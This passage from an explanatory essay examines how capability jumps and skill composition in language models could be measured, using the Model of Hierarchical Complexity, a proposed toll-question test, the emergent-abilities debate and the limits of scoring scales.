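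This is roughly the saltus pattern, although the component scores are too close to perfect to show a general improvement. He and colleagues also point out that whole tasks expose a model to intermediate results it never sees when practising single steps, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with those results.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied structure more directly by representing each Countdown solution as a tree. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and could use some tree shapes they had never seen in training. Trees that were deeper on the right remained harder for them than other trees of the same depth. The MHC gives mirror-image trees the same order, so order can't explain this difference. The difference may arise because models write from left to right.

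The MHC also changes the interpretation of Yuan's levels. For the string "aab", removing repeats and then doubling each letter gives "aabb", but doubling first gives "ab". This pair of functions is a coordination because the sequence matters. Reversing a string and doubling its letters is only chaining, because the result is the same either way. Adding a third function usually makes the problem longer without raising its order, since it adds a simple action to a more complex one. The important step is therefore from Level 1 to Level 2, and success at higher levels mainly shows that the model can use the new skill repeatedly. Yuan's experiment is probably the best evidence of reorganization in a language model of this size, although it would be stronger if the Level 2 score counted only pairs whose sequence matters.

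### Do these findings apply to frontier models?

Some early changes seem similar across model sizes. Induction heads form at a predictable point whatever the model's size, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models first learn how common individual words are and then rely more on longer sequences. But these are basic parts of predicting text, and later abilities need not develop as regularly.

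The results on combining skills also hold for somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. After training on joined pairs, models with 4 to 30 billion parameters did better on joined triples than models trained on the original problems. The smallest rose from 40% to 69%, and the largest from 58% to 78%. These models could already solve many triples without training on joined pairs, so the training improved a skill they already had.

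Frontier models are much harder to study. Their developers rarely publish what they trained on, and the models learn many skills at once, so a sudden gain in one may not show in their average performance. Testing a frontier model on invented functions can rule out that it memorized the answers, but it may still have learned to nest functions much earlier from ordinary program code. Researchers would need its early checkpoints to find out.

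## How could a hierarchical complexity test be built for language models?

Nobody seems to have tested a language model with the MHC yet, so the design below is a proposal that combines the scale's rules with parts of existing AI tests.

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest existing test. It contains 260 handwritten everyday problems, each requiring one common-sense choice and one arithmetic operation. In one problem, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model must say how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical tools. Two more questions test the steps separately. One is which tools are electrical, and the other is how many items there are if the drill, the cords and the blower go into the cabinet. The 61 models typically got both single steps right in about 75% of cases, but answered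 only 42% of the combined questions correctly. People got both single steps right in 79% of cases and answered 83% of the combined questions correctly.

However, a combined question also gives the model two things to do at once. AgentCoMa has no questions with two unrelated steps, so it can't show how much of the drop comes just from having two things to do. A better test would include such questions.

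### Components, chains and coordinations

Suppose an imaginary port charges ships a toll, and four adjustments can change it. A brin adds 6, a dask doubles the toll, a folm subtracts 4 and a wemp triples it. Every question defines these words. The test has four types of question:

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The toll is 5. Apply a dask. | 10 |
| Separate chain | Four ships have a toll of 5 each. Apply a brin to the first, a dask to the second, a folm to the third and a wemp to the fourth. | 11, 10, 1, 15 |
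| Running chain | The toll is 5. Apply two brins and two folms. | 9 |
| Coordination | The toll is 5. Apply a folm, a wemp, a brin and a dask. The wemp comes last, the dask after the brin, and the folm after the dask. | 54 |

In the coordination question, the toll goes from 5 to 11, 22, 18 and finally 54. Its components are order 7 and their sequence matters, so the question is order 8. Both kinds of chain stay at order 7.

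Only one of the 24 possible sequences gives 54, so a model that picked a sequence at random would be right about 4% of the time. If the folm came before the dask, the answer would be 42, and four sequences would give it. The program that writes the questions should try every sequence and keep only questions where exactly one gives the correct answer.

The question also shouldn't list the adjustments in the right sequence, because following a list of instructions is only an order 6 task. But working out a sequence from rules is a separate skill, so some component questions should ask only for the sequence, and the chains should include similar rules even though these don't affect the chains' answers. Including them also keeps the questions about equally long.

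The two kinds of chain control for different problems. A running chain requires the model to carry a result from step to step, which is hard even without any new arrangement. He et al. found that accuracy fell sharply when models had to repeat a single operation many times, since one early error corrupts everything after it. They also call their tasks chains, but each step in them depends on the one before, and the order can matter. Half the running chains should use only brins and folms and the other half only dasks and wemps, so that all four components appear equally often.

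A separate chain measures how much accuracy a model loses when it does several unrelated things in one answer. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, then put several of them, unchanged, in one prompt. Accuracy fell more than single-task error rates would predict. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on difficult science questions when a prompt contained ten of them.

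The likely reason is that the models reasoned less about each task. In a typical case, the reasoning per task shrank in proportion to k^-0.54, where k is the number of tasks, so each of four tasks would get a little under half the usual amount of reasoning. Accuracy didn't fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, so the effect on toll questions may be small. But the effect varies between models, so testers should measure it rather than assume that errors multiply.

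### Separating knowledge from structure

The toll questions require almost no outside knowledge. A second version can require more without changing the order of complexity. For example, a brin could add the atomic number of carbon (6), and a dask could multiply the toll by the atomic number of helium (2). A model that only learned more chemistry would improve on this version, including its component questions, but not on the plain version. A model that got better at coordination should improve on the coordination questions in both. Bean and colleagues advise testing required knowledge separately, so testers should also ask for the atomic numbers directly.

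Arithmetic is another possible source of error. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer GSM8K problems with an expression, which a program then evaluates. In the toll test, the model would write ((5 + 6) × 2 - 4) × 3. Testers would then not mistake an arithmetic slip for a failure of coordination, and they could see how the model had arranged the steps. They should keep this score separate from the score for answers given as plain numbers.

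### New questions for every test

A program can vary the starting toll from 1 to 50 and the number in each adjustment from 2 to 9. With 24 sequences, that gives about 4.9 million coordination questions, before discarding those with more than one correct sequence. A model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers.

Testers can still accidentally fit the test to a model if they keep changing the prompt until the score looks right. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of governments, calls mixing tuning questions with final test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for improving the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. If a program writes the questions, testers can generate the final set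 after they have settled on the prompt.

A model can still learn the format when the numbers are new, so the test needs several unrelated domains, such as tolls, rows of coloured tiles and train timetables, and testers should keep at least one unpublished. Using several domains also avoids a weakness of the laundry study, in which the questions at each order of complexity shared a template.

### With and without help

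Fischer's distinction between what people can do alone and what they can do with support suggests testing each model under several conditions:

- it must answer immediately;
- it may reason in writing, up to a fixed limit;
- it also gets a worked example with different adjustments;
- it may also use a calculator or run code.

The model should get the same number of attempts in each condition.

Help can change a model's score without changing how well it reasons. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that when four models that process both speech and text had to reason step by step, all four improved on combined factual questions, by 2 to 15 percentage points, but one became 11 points worse at combined mathematics questions. Another seemed to gain 42 points in mathematics, but it had mainly become better at putting its answers in the tags that the scoring program searched. When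 a language model read the answers instead, the gain nearly disappeared.

### Stating the prediction first

The International Network's guidance recommends preregistration, recording and approving the planned experiments before testing begins. The guidance is for running existing tests and explicitly excludes building new ones, but preregistration is at least as useful for a new test. With so many question types and conditions, a researcher could find a pattern that looks like reorganization in almost any set of results.

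For the plain version of the questions, the predictions would be roughly these:

| Change in the model | Components | Chains | Coordination | Coordination in a new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| More reliable at everything | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Learned template | Same | Same | Up | Same |
| More room to reason | Same | Up | Up | Up |
| Reorganization | Same | Same | Up | Up |

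A new format might be a story in which a clerk mentions the adjustments out of order. Gains that come from more room to reason should disappear when testers restore the old limit. Researchers should say in advance how large a change must be to count. Real models will often change in several of these ways at once.

### A worked example

Suppose Model A is an early checkpoint and Model B a later one. Each answers 400 component questions, 400 chains and 400 coordination questions:

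| | Each component | Chain, if errors are independent | Chain, measured | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Model B | 97% | 89% | 87% | 86% |

If Model A gets each component right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get all four parts of a chain right in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. It gets 77%, so handling four things at once lowers its score by a few points. On coordination questions, which use the same components, it gets only 35%. Model B does almost as well on coordination questions as on chains.

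Better components explain little of the improvement. Model B scores 86%, but it would score about 87% × 35/77 ≈ 40% if it lost the same proportion of its answers to bad arrangement as Model A.

The result is similar on the Rasch scale. The component questions became about 0.5 logits easier and the coordination questions about 2.4 logits easier, so the saltus shift is the difference, about 1.9 logits. Its standard error is about 0.4 with 400 independent questions of each type. If Model B had improved by 2.4 logits on both types, it would have answered about 2 component questions wrong, but it answered 12 wrong.

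This suggests that Model B has become better at coordination, but other explanations remain.

Model B may have **learned a template** from training on similar questions. Such training helped the models in *Composition-RL* a lot. Training on the components alone is less likely to produce Model B's result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had become good at two separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning mostly failed at problems that required both.

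If Model B falls back to 40% when the format changes, it has probably learned a template, which counts as accumulation. If it keeps its score across several new formats, a learned template becomes a less plausible explanation. The boundary isn't sharp, because a template that works for every format would be hard to distinguish from a general ability to coordinate.

Correlated errors can't explain Model A's low score. A model's mistakes may tend to fall on the same questions, such as those with large numbers. But if it scores 95% on each of four components, it must get all four right on at least 80% of questions (if no two mistakes fall on the same question) and at most 95% (if the mistakes always coincide). Only a drop in the component abilities themselves could lower this share further, and the chains test for that.

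Correlated errors matter more for judging Model B, for which the same calculation gives a range of 88% to 97%. If its mistakes mostly coincide, it should score close to 97%, and its actual score of 86% means it still has some trouble with coordination.

Mistakes on the two steps in AgentCoMa seem nearly independent. Llama 3.1 8B got 81.1% of the first steps and 83.9% of the second steps right. If the mistakes were independent, it would get both steps right 68.0% of the time, and the actual figure was 68.3%. To check this in a new test, researchers need the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it is harder to establish what AI tests measure without such data.

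Model B may simply write more before answering. Testers can check this by swapping the two models' limits on reasoning length. If Model A reaches 80% with more room, it could already coordinate the steps and only needed that support. If Model B drops to 40% with less room, its improvement also depends on writing more.

The main comparison should be run without tools. A calculator would prevent arithmetic errors but wouldn't work out the sequence. With code, however, a model could write a program that tries all 24 sequences and checks them against the rules. Writing that program takes a different kind of coordination, which makes the result harder to interpret.

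### Does the test measure coordination?

Even if Model B's result passes these checks, it might only show that the model is good at toll problems. Recent work on construct validity gives good reason to worry about this.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree more than those of benchmarks that measure different things (discriminant validity). Reasoning benchmarks failed the discriminant validity test because their rankings agreed with those of knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another.

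An analysis of individual questions gave the same result. Desai and colleagues compared two Rasch-type models on pairs of benchmarks. The first gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved the AUROC by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

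This shows that calling a benchmark a reasoning test is not enough to establish that it measures reasoning separately from knowledge. It doesn't prove that the two are the same in language models, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which makes strong models do well on everything. Whether two benchmarks used the same scoring format predicted the similarity of their rankings about twice as strongly as whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

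The toll test should have to pass a similar check. For each model, researchers could subtract the coordination score from the chain score, which removes much of the effect of general ability. Models with a large difference on toll questions should also have one on tile and timetable questions. If they don't, the test measures something specific to tolls. All the questions should use the same answer format, so that the format can't produce the correlation by itself.

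### One task, several decompositions

Commons and colleagues say the actions at each stage must be specified unambiguously. Specifying them is easy for tolls but can be hard elsewhere.

One of He and colleagues' tasks is to build a binary search tree, a branching diagram with smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. Inserting 2, 1 and 3 puts 2 at the top with a branch on each side, while inserting 1, 2 and 3 produces a single line. The MHC's test is to try every sequence, and because the sequence changes the result here, the task counts as a coordination. But the task also consists of repeating one action, and Commons and Richards say that repetition doesn't raise a task's order. Two careful analysts could therefore assign the task different orders.

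The order an analyst assigns to a task also depends on which actions they treat as basic. Finding an average requires adding and then dividing, so it is one order above simple arithmetic. An analyst who treats averaging as basic will place every task built on it one order too low.

He and colleagues draw a decomposition as a graph, with a point for each use of a skill and an arrow wherever one result feeds into another step. The graph doesn't determine a task's order, but researchers could publish one with every type of question so that others can see exactly where they disagree.

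### A model may take another route

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model coordinated the intended steps. The adjustments in the example turn a starting toll x into ((x + 6) × 2 - 4) × 3, which equals 6x + 24. A model that had practised this combination often enough could learn to multiply by 6 and add 24 instead of applying the four adjustments. Changing the numbers and the sequence in every question makes that shortcut useless, but there may be other shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

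Real models take different routes. In the two-step tasks of Khandelwal and Pavlick, accuracy was only weakly related to how clearly the intermediate answer showed up inside the model (r² = 0.22), so a high score is weak evidence of which route the model took. Researchers with access to a model's internals could look for 11, 22 and 18 while it works on the example. With other models, they can read the written reasoning, though it may leave out some of what led to the answer.

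The MHC manual gives people credit only for the coordinated method, but applying that rule strictly to language models would be a mistake if the aim is to find out what they can do. A model that reliably gets the right answer by an unknown method has the capability, even if it doesn't have the reasoning structure the test was designed to detect.

### Human orders and model difficulty

The MHC's orders predict difficulty well for people, at least in the middle of the scale, but there is less reason to expect this for models. In AgentCoMa, models struggled to combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step. They had little or no such trouble on older benchmarks where both steps were arithmetic or both were factual. Many two-step arithmetic problems are also coordinations, so the number of coordinations can't explain the difference. Alazraki and colleagues found that mixed problems were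 relatively rare in training data, which seems a better explanation.

Tasks that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Li and colleagues found that when a prompt contained several tasks, a model mostly failed the same ones regardless of how many there were, with a correlation of 0.81. Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24. So before assigning any model a stage, researchers should check across many models, from several developers, that questions of order 8 are harder than those of order 7, and so on up the scale.

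The strongest current models would probably get nearly all the toll questions right, so the test would mainly be useful for small models, early checkpoints and models that must answer immediately. Harder questions can come from higher orders, and the laundry problems show how to write them up to order 11. Above that, few tasks have a single right answer, and experts may disagree about a task's order. Several experts should classify each type of question independently, without seeing how models did on it, and the test should leave out any type on which the experts disagree.

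### What would count against the scale?

The most direct evidence against using the MHC for models would be a model that reliably solves coordination questions while failing the components they require. Some existing results look like this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy on simple and composite tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached a fixed level of accuracy no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it reached that level before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both.

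These 22 exceptions are a reason for caution, but they don't refute the scale. The three strongest all involved giving a word's first letter, so there may have been something odd about that task. Many of the composites also aren't coordinations, because the order of their steps doesn't matter. For example, a model can turn "run" into "RUNNING" by changing either the ending or the capitals first. Order does matter when it has to translate "hola" and reverse the result. To test the MHC, researchers would have to separate these two kinds of task and check whether exceptions persist among the coordinations.

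Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that composite tasks have something in common beyond their parts. They used a model's progress on tasks that it represented similarly to a composite task to predict how its accuracy on the composite task would develop. The average error was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the similar tasks included other composites, and 0.24 when they included only simple tasks.

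Other results would also be bad for the scale:

- Chains and coordination questions of equal length turn out to be equally hard for most models.
- The number of steps, or how often similar questions appear in training data, predicts difficulty as well as order does.
- A model's difficulty with coordination in one domain says nothing about its difficulty in another.
- Trained analysts can't agree on the order of ordinary tasks.

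A single model that breaks the pattern wouldn't be enough reason to stop assigning stages to language models, since its training might have been unusual. But researchers should stop if any of these results holds across many models and several domains. They could still compare chains with coordination questions to test whether a particular model had become better at combining particular skills, because that comparison doesn't require a universal scale.

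## Can the choice of scale create or hide a jump?

A harsh scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, and a test that is much too hard or too easy can hide a real jump. AI researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly using the term "emergent abilities".

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers thought its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, with the same basic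 design, beat guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model's mistakes are independent, and an answer counts only if all ten steps are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes it 60% of the time.

| Success on each step | Average steps right (of 10) | Whole task right |
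|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The last column stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, although the model improves steadily at every step.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring of this kind explains most reported emergent abilities. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Success on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when only a perfect answer counted, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two of its 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice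 grading. That figure would be weaker evidence if those two methods were also used to score most of the tasks. The arithmetic results are better evidence because only the scoring changed.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets 60% of steps right will complete 0.6% of the ten-step tasks, so on a test of 100 tasks it has a 55% chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

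A well-known example shows how much the appearance of a jump can depend on the score. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results for three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer consists of three digits that the model gets right independently, the success rates per digit are the cube roots of these numbers, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. By this measure, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points per doubling of model size before the supposed jump and 13 during it, so progress slowed. Real errors are not independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil several digits, but the calculation is still a good reason not to read too much into the 80%.

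Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that even among small models that scored near chance, the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers. But they considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't consist of many steps.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

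In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was the same for models of different sizes. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, it also appeared in the probability models gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score.

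The Brier score, a continuous score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. With four options, a model that picks one at random and is always certain averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less overconfident. The same doubt applies to Schaeffer's result that the sudden gains of Google's LaMDA models became smooth when measured with the Brier score.

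Du's curves bend rather than jump, because the scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. A forecast based only on the flat part would still have missed the climb.

Chance can also make progress look abrupt. Developers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success.

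A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | One run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Small | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| Medium | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Large | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The last column shows the most likely outcome for a developer who trains one model of each size. There is a jump between the second and third sizes, but another developer with the same method and worse luck could see the jump one size later.

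The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. So each run had either learned to add longer numbers or failed to, and only the size at which runs learned this was partly luck. But no run could succeed below a minimum size, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Such a split doesn't always reflect a difference in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its top layer, and trained it again on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. They did this 80 times. One cluster of models scored near 0%, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The first cluster had failed to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that some of the models had suddenly acquired knowledge of law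 and physics.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of an abrupt change in ability. The researchers followed small models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing varied from run to run, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. When the researchers copied attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the model gained most of the missing ability. This is hard to explain as an artifact of scoring. However, most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took 500 steps would look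 instantaneous.

A true break is also possible in principle. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Layers come in whole numbers, so adding one can take a model from being unable to solve the task to being able to learn it. This result doesn't establish whether any of the abilities on Wei's list depend on such a minimum.

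### Does it matter if the jump comes from the score?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than -2.591, but it is still wrong. For many uses, the all-or-nothing result is what matters. If a ten-step computer attack works only when every step does, a rise in its success rate from 11% to 60% makes it much more dangerous, even if the individual steps improved smoothly.

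Smoother scores would still be very useful if researchers could use them to predict the all-or-nothing result. Wei saw little evidence that they could, and a later study by a team that included all three "mirage" authors helps explain why. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer followed training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers considered only the listed options and rescaled those options' probabilities to add up to 100%, this fell to about 40%.

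Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right answer doubles from 4% to 8%, while that of a wrong one rises from 3% to 10%. The model has improved by the smooth measure, but its chosen answer has changed from right to wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Using the Brier score instead did not restore predictability.

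By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed but was not settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internals during single training runs. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes to the score, the prompt and the selection of questions, and whether a mechanism can account for it.

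Krakauer and colleagues think it is a mistake to focus on suddenness. In their view, emergence requires a new internal organization that allows a simpler description of the system, and it can arise gradually. This kind of emergence is close to reorganization, which also need not be sudden, as the simulated balance-scale network showed.

### Order without distance

The dispute about emergent abilities is partly about what kind of scale a test score is. An ordinal scale gives only an order, while an interval scale also gives distances, so a rise from 15 to 20 is as large as one from 25 to 30. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies leaderboards as ordinal because they show which of two models is better but not by how much.

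An ordinal scale only ranks results, so the sizes of the steps between scores have no meaning. Suppose a model's successive scores on such a scale are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The last step looks twice as big as the others, but 1, 2, 3 and 3.1 would describe the same results equally well and make it look tiny.

The Rasch model seems to solve this problem, since its logits look like equal units. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, found that psychometricians disagree about whether they are. Some regard logits as an interval scale, while others accept only the order. The sceptics' main argument is that researchers can stretch the scale without making the model fit any worse. If A is e raised to the ability in logits and D is e raised to the difficulty, the Rasch formula becomes

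P = A / (A + D)

This gives exactly the same chance of success on every question, but the distances are different:

| Checkpoint | Ability in logits | The same ability as A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 |

The model improves at a constant rate in logits, but on the other scale its last step is more than seven times as big as its first. Both descriptions fit the test answers equally well, so we can't tell from the answers which one is right.

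Schools have had this problem for decades when measuring children's growth. Schulz and Nicewander (1997) note in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* that differences between children seem to grow with age on scales based on age or school grade, but stay constant or shrink on scales built with models like Rasch's. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* compares eight scales built from the same reading tests in Colorado. The children's apparent growth depended on how much each scale stretched or compressed the results.

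Some evidence of reorganization holds however the scale is stretched. In the first section's example, Model A did better on fact questions and Model B did better on combination questions, which no single ability scale can produce, whatever its units. The toll example is weaker evidence because both kinds of question became easier between the two checkpoints, so the estimated shift depends on the Rasch model having the right shape. Testers can be more confident if they also find two models where one does better on component questions and the other does better on coordination questions.

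### Steep rises and true breaks

Stretching a scale smoothly can make a rise steeper or gentler, but it can't create or remove a true break. If a model's ability passes through every value between 3 and 5, it will also rise without a gap on the stretched scale. If it skips from 3 to 5, there will still be a gap, though perhaps a small one.

The word "emergent" often conflates steep rises with breaks. Success on the ten-step task is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power. This is a smooth function, so it produces a steep rise but never a break. A pass mark can produce a break. If a hidden score climbs through 48, 49, 50 and 51 and the pass mark is 50, the result changes from fail to pass, although nothing special happened at 50. Multiple-choice grading has the same effect on each question, because the model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most probable.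 Averaging over many questions usually smooths the result again, unless most of them change from wrong to right at about the same time.

Steep rises and true breaks are hard to tell apart because there are so few models to compare. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If the middle one fails a test and the largest passes, the ability could have appeared anywhere between those sizes, suddenly or gradually. Wei accepts that a finer series of models might show a smooth curve, but argues that this would not help a forecaster who has seen only the flat part. Checkpoints are much closer together, and a developer who sees a jump between two of them can often repeat that part of the training run and save more checkpoints to examine.

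### What this means for stages

The MHC's orders are a ranking, and nobody has proven that they are equally spaced. A model that moves from order 8 to 9 in one year and from 9 to 11 in the next has therefore not necessarily progressed twice as fast in the second year.

Average stages have the same weakness. Suppose Model X reaches order 8 in one subject and 11 in another, while Model Y reaches 9 in both. X has the higher average, 9.5 against 9. But if the step from 8 to 9 is three times as big as each of the next two, orders 8 to 11 lie at 0, 3, 4 and 5, and Y has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. The ranking depends on an assumption about spacing that nobody has tested for language models.

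A stage is also a pass mark, so it can create breaks of its own. With the manual's 95% standard, two models might develop like this on order 10 tasks, assuming both have already mastered order 9:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 91% | 94% | 97% | Rises from 9 to 10 |
| Model Y | 20% | 60% | 94% | Stays at 9 |

Only Model X changed stage, even though Model Y changed far more. Testers should therefore publish the success rate at every order along with the stage.

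### Floors and ceilings

A test can also hide a change because its questions are too hard or too easy. The next table shows a model that improves in steps of 2 logits on equally difficult questions. In the last column, the questions have four options, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

| Ability minus difficulty | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| -6 | 0.2% | 25.2% |
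| -4 | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| -2 | 12% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Most of the visible progress happens in the middle of the accuracy range, even though every step in logits is the same size. Near the floor, even 1,000 multiple-choice questions could not reliably distinguish 25.2% from 26.3%. A model could reorganize its reasoning there with no visible change in its score, for instance if it learned to combine steps that it still usually got wrong. Near the ceiling, a rise from 90% to 99% looks smaller than one from 50% to 65%, but it is almost four times as large in logits.

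A common precaution is to drop benchmarks that no longer separate models. Desai and colleagues excluded four because the best model barely beat the median one. They also compared rankings instead of scores, which avoids any assumption about the distances between scores. But a model that leads by one point has the same rank as one that leads by thirty, so rankings can't show how big a jump was.

Another approach is to combine tests of very different difficulty, so that some are always in their useful range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by fitting one scale to models' average scores on many benchmarks. This reduces the problem of floors and ceilings, but the result still depends on arbitrary choices. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, which can widen or narrow the gaps between models even though their answers haven't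 changed.

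## Could such tests warn of a dangerous capability in time?

Current tests can reveal a capability jump, a rise in ability much larger than the earlier trend predicts, but usually after the developer has trained the model. They rarely show whether reorganization caused the jump. A complexity test could help by finding dangerous tasks whose parts a model has mastered but can't yet combine. A jump may be close on those tasks, but the test could not show that a model is safe.

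### How developers look for general jumps

One tool for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built with the method of the Rosetta Stone paper. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Wherever the same models have taken several benchmarks, their scores show how hard those benchmarks are relative to each other, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The expected score on a benchmark is

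score = 1 / (1 + e^-(slope × (capability - difficulty)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added for each benchmark. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Between those two points, scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.4 would rise from 2% to 98%. With a slope of 0.1, they would rise only from 27% to 73%. The steeper benchmark measures small differences well but soon stops being useful as models improve.

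Anthropic used its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic calculated a slope ratio:

1. Take the best score of each Anthropic model, and drop models that didn't set a new record.
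2. Choose one of the three models before the newest as a breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

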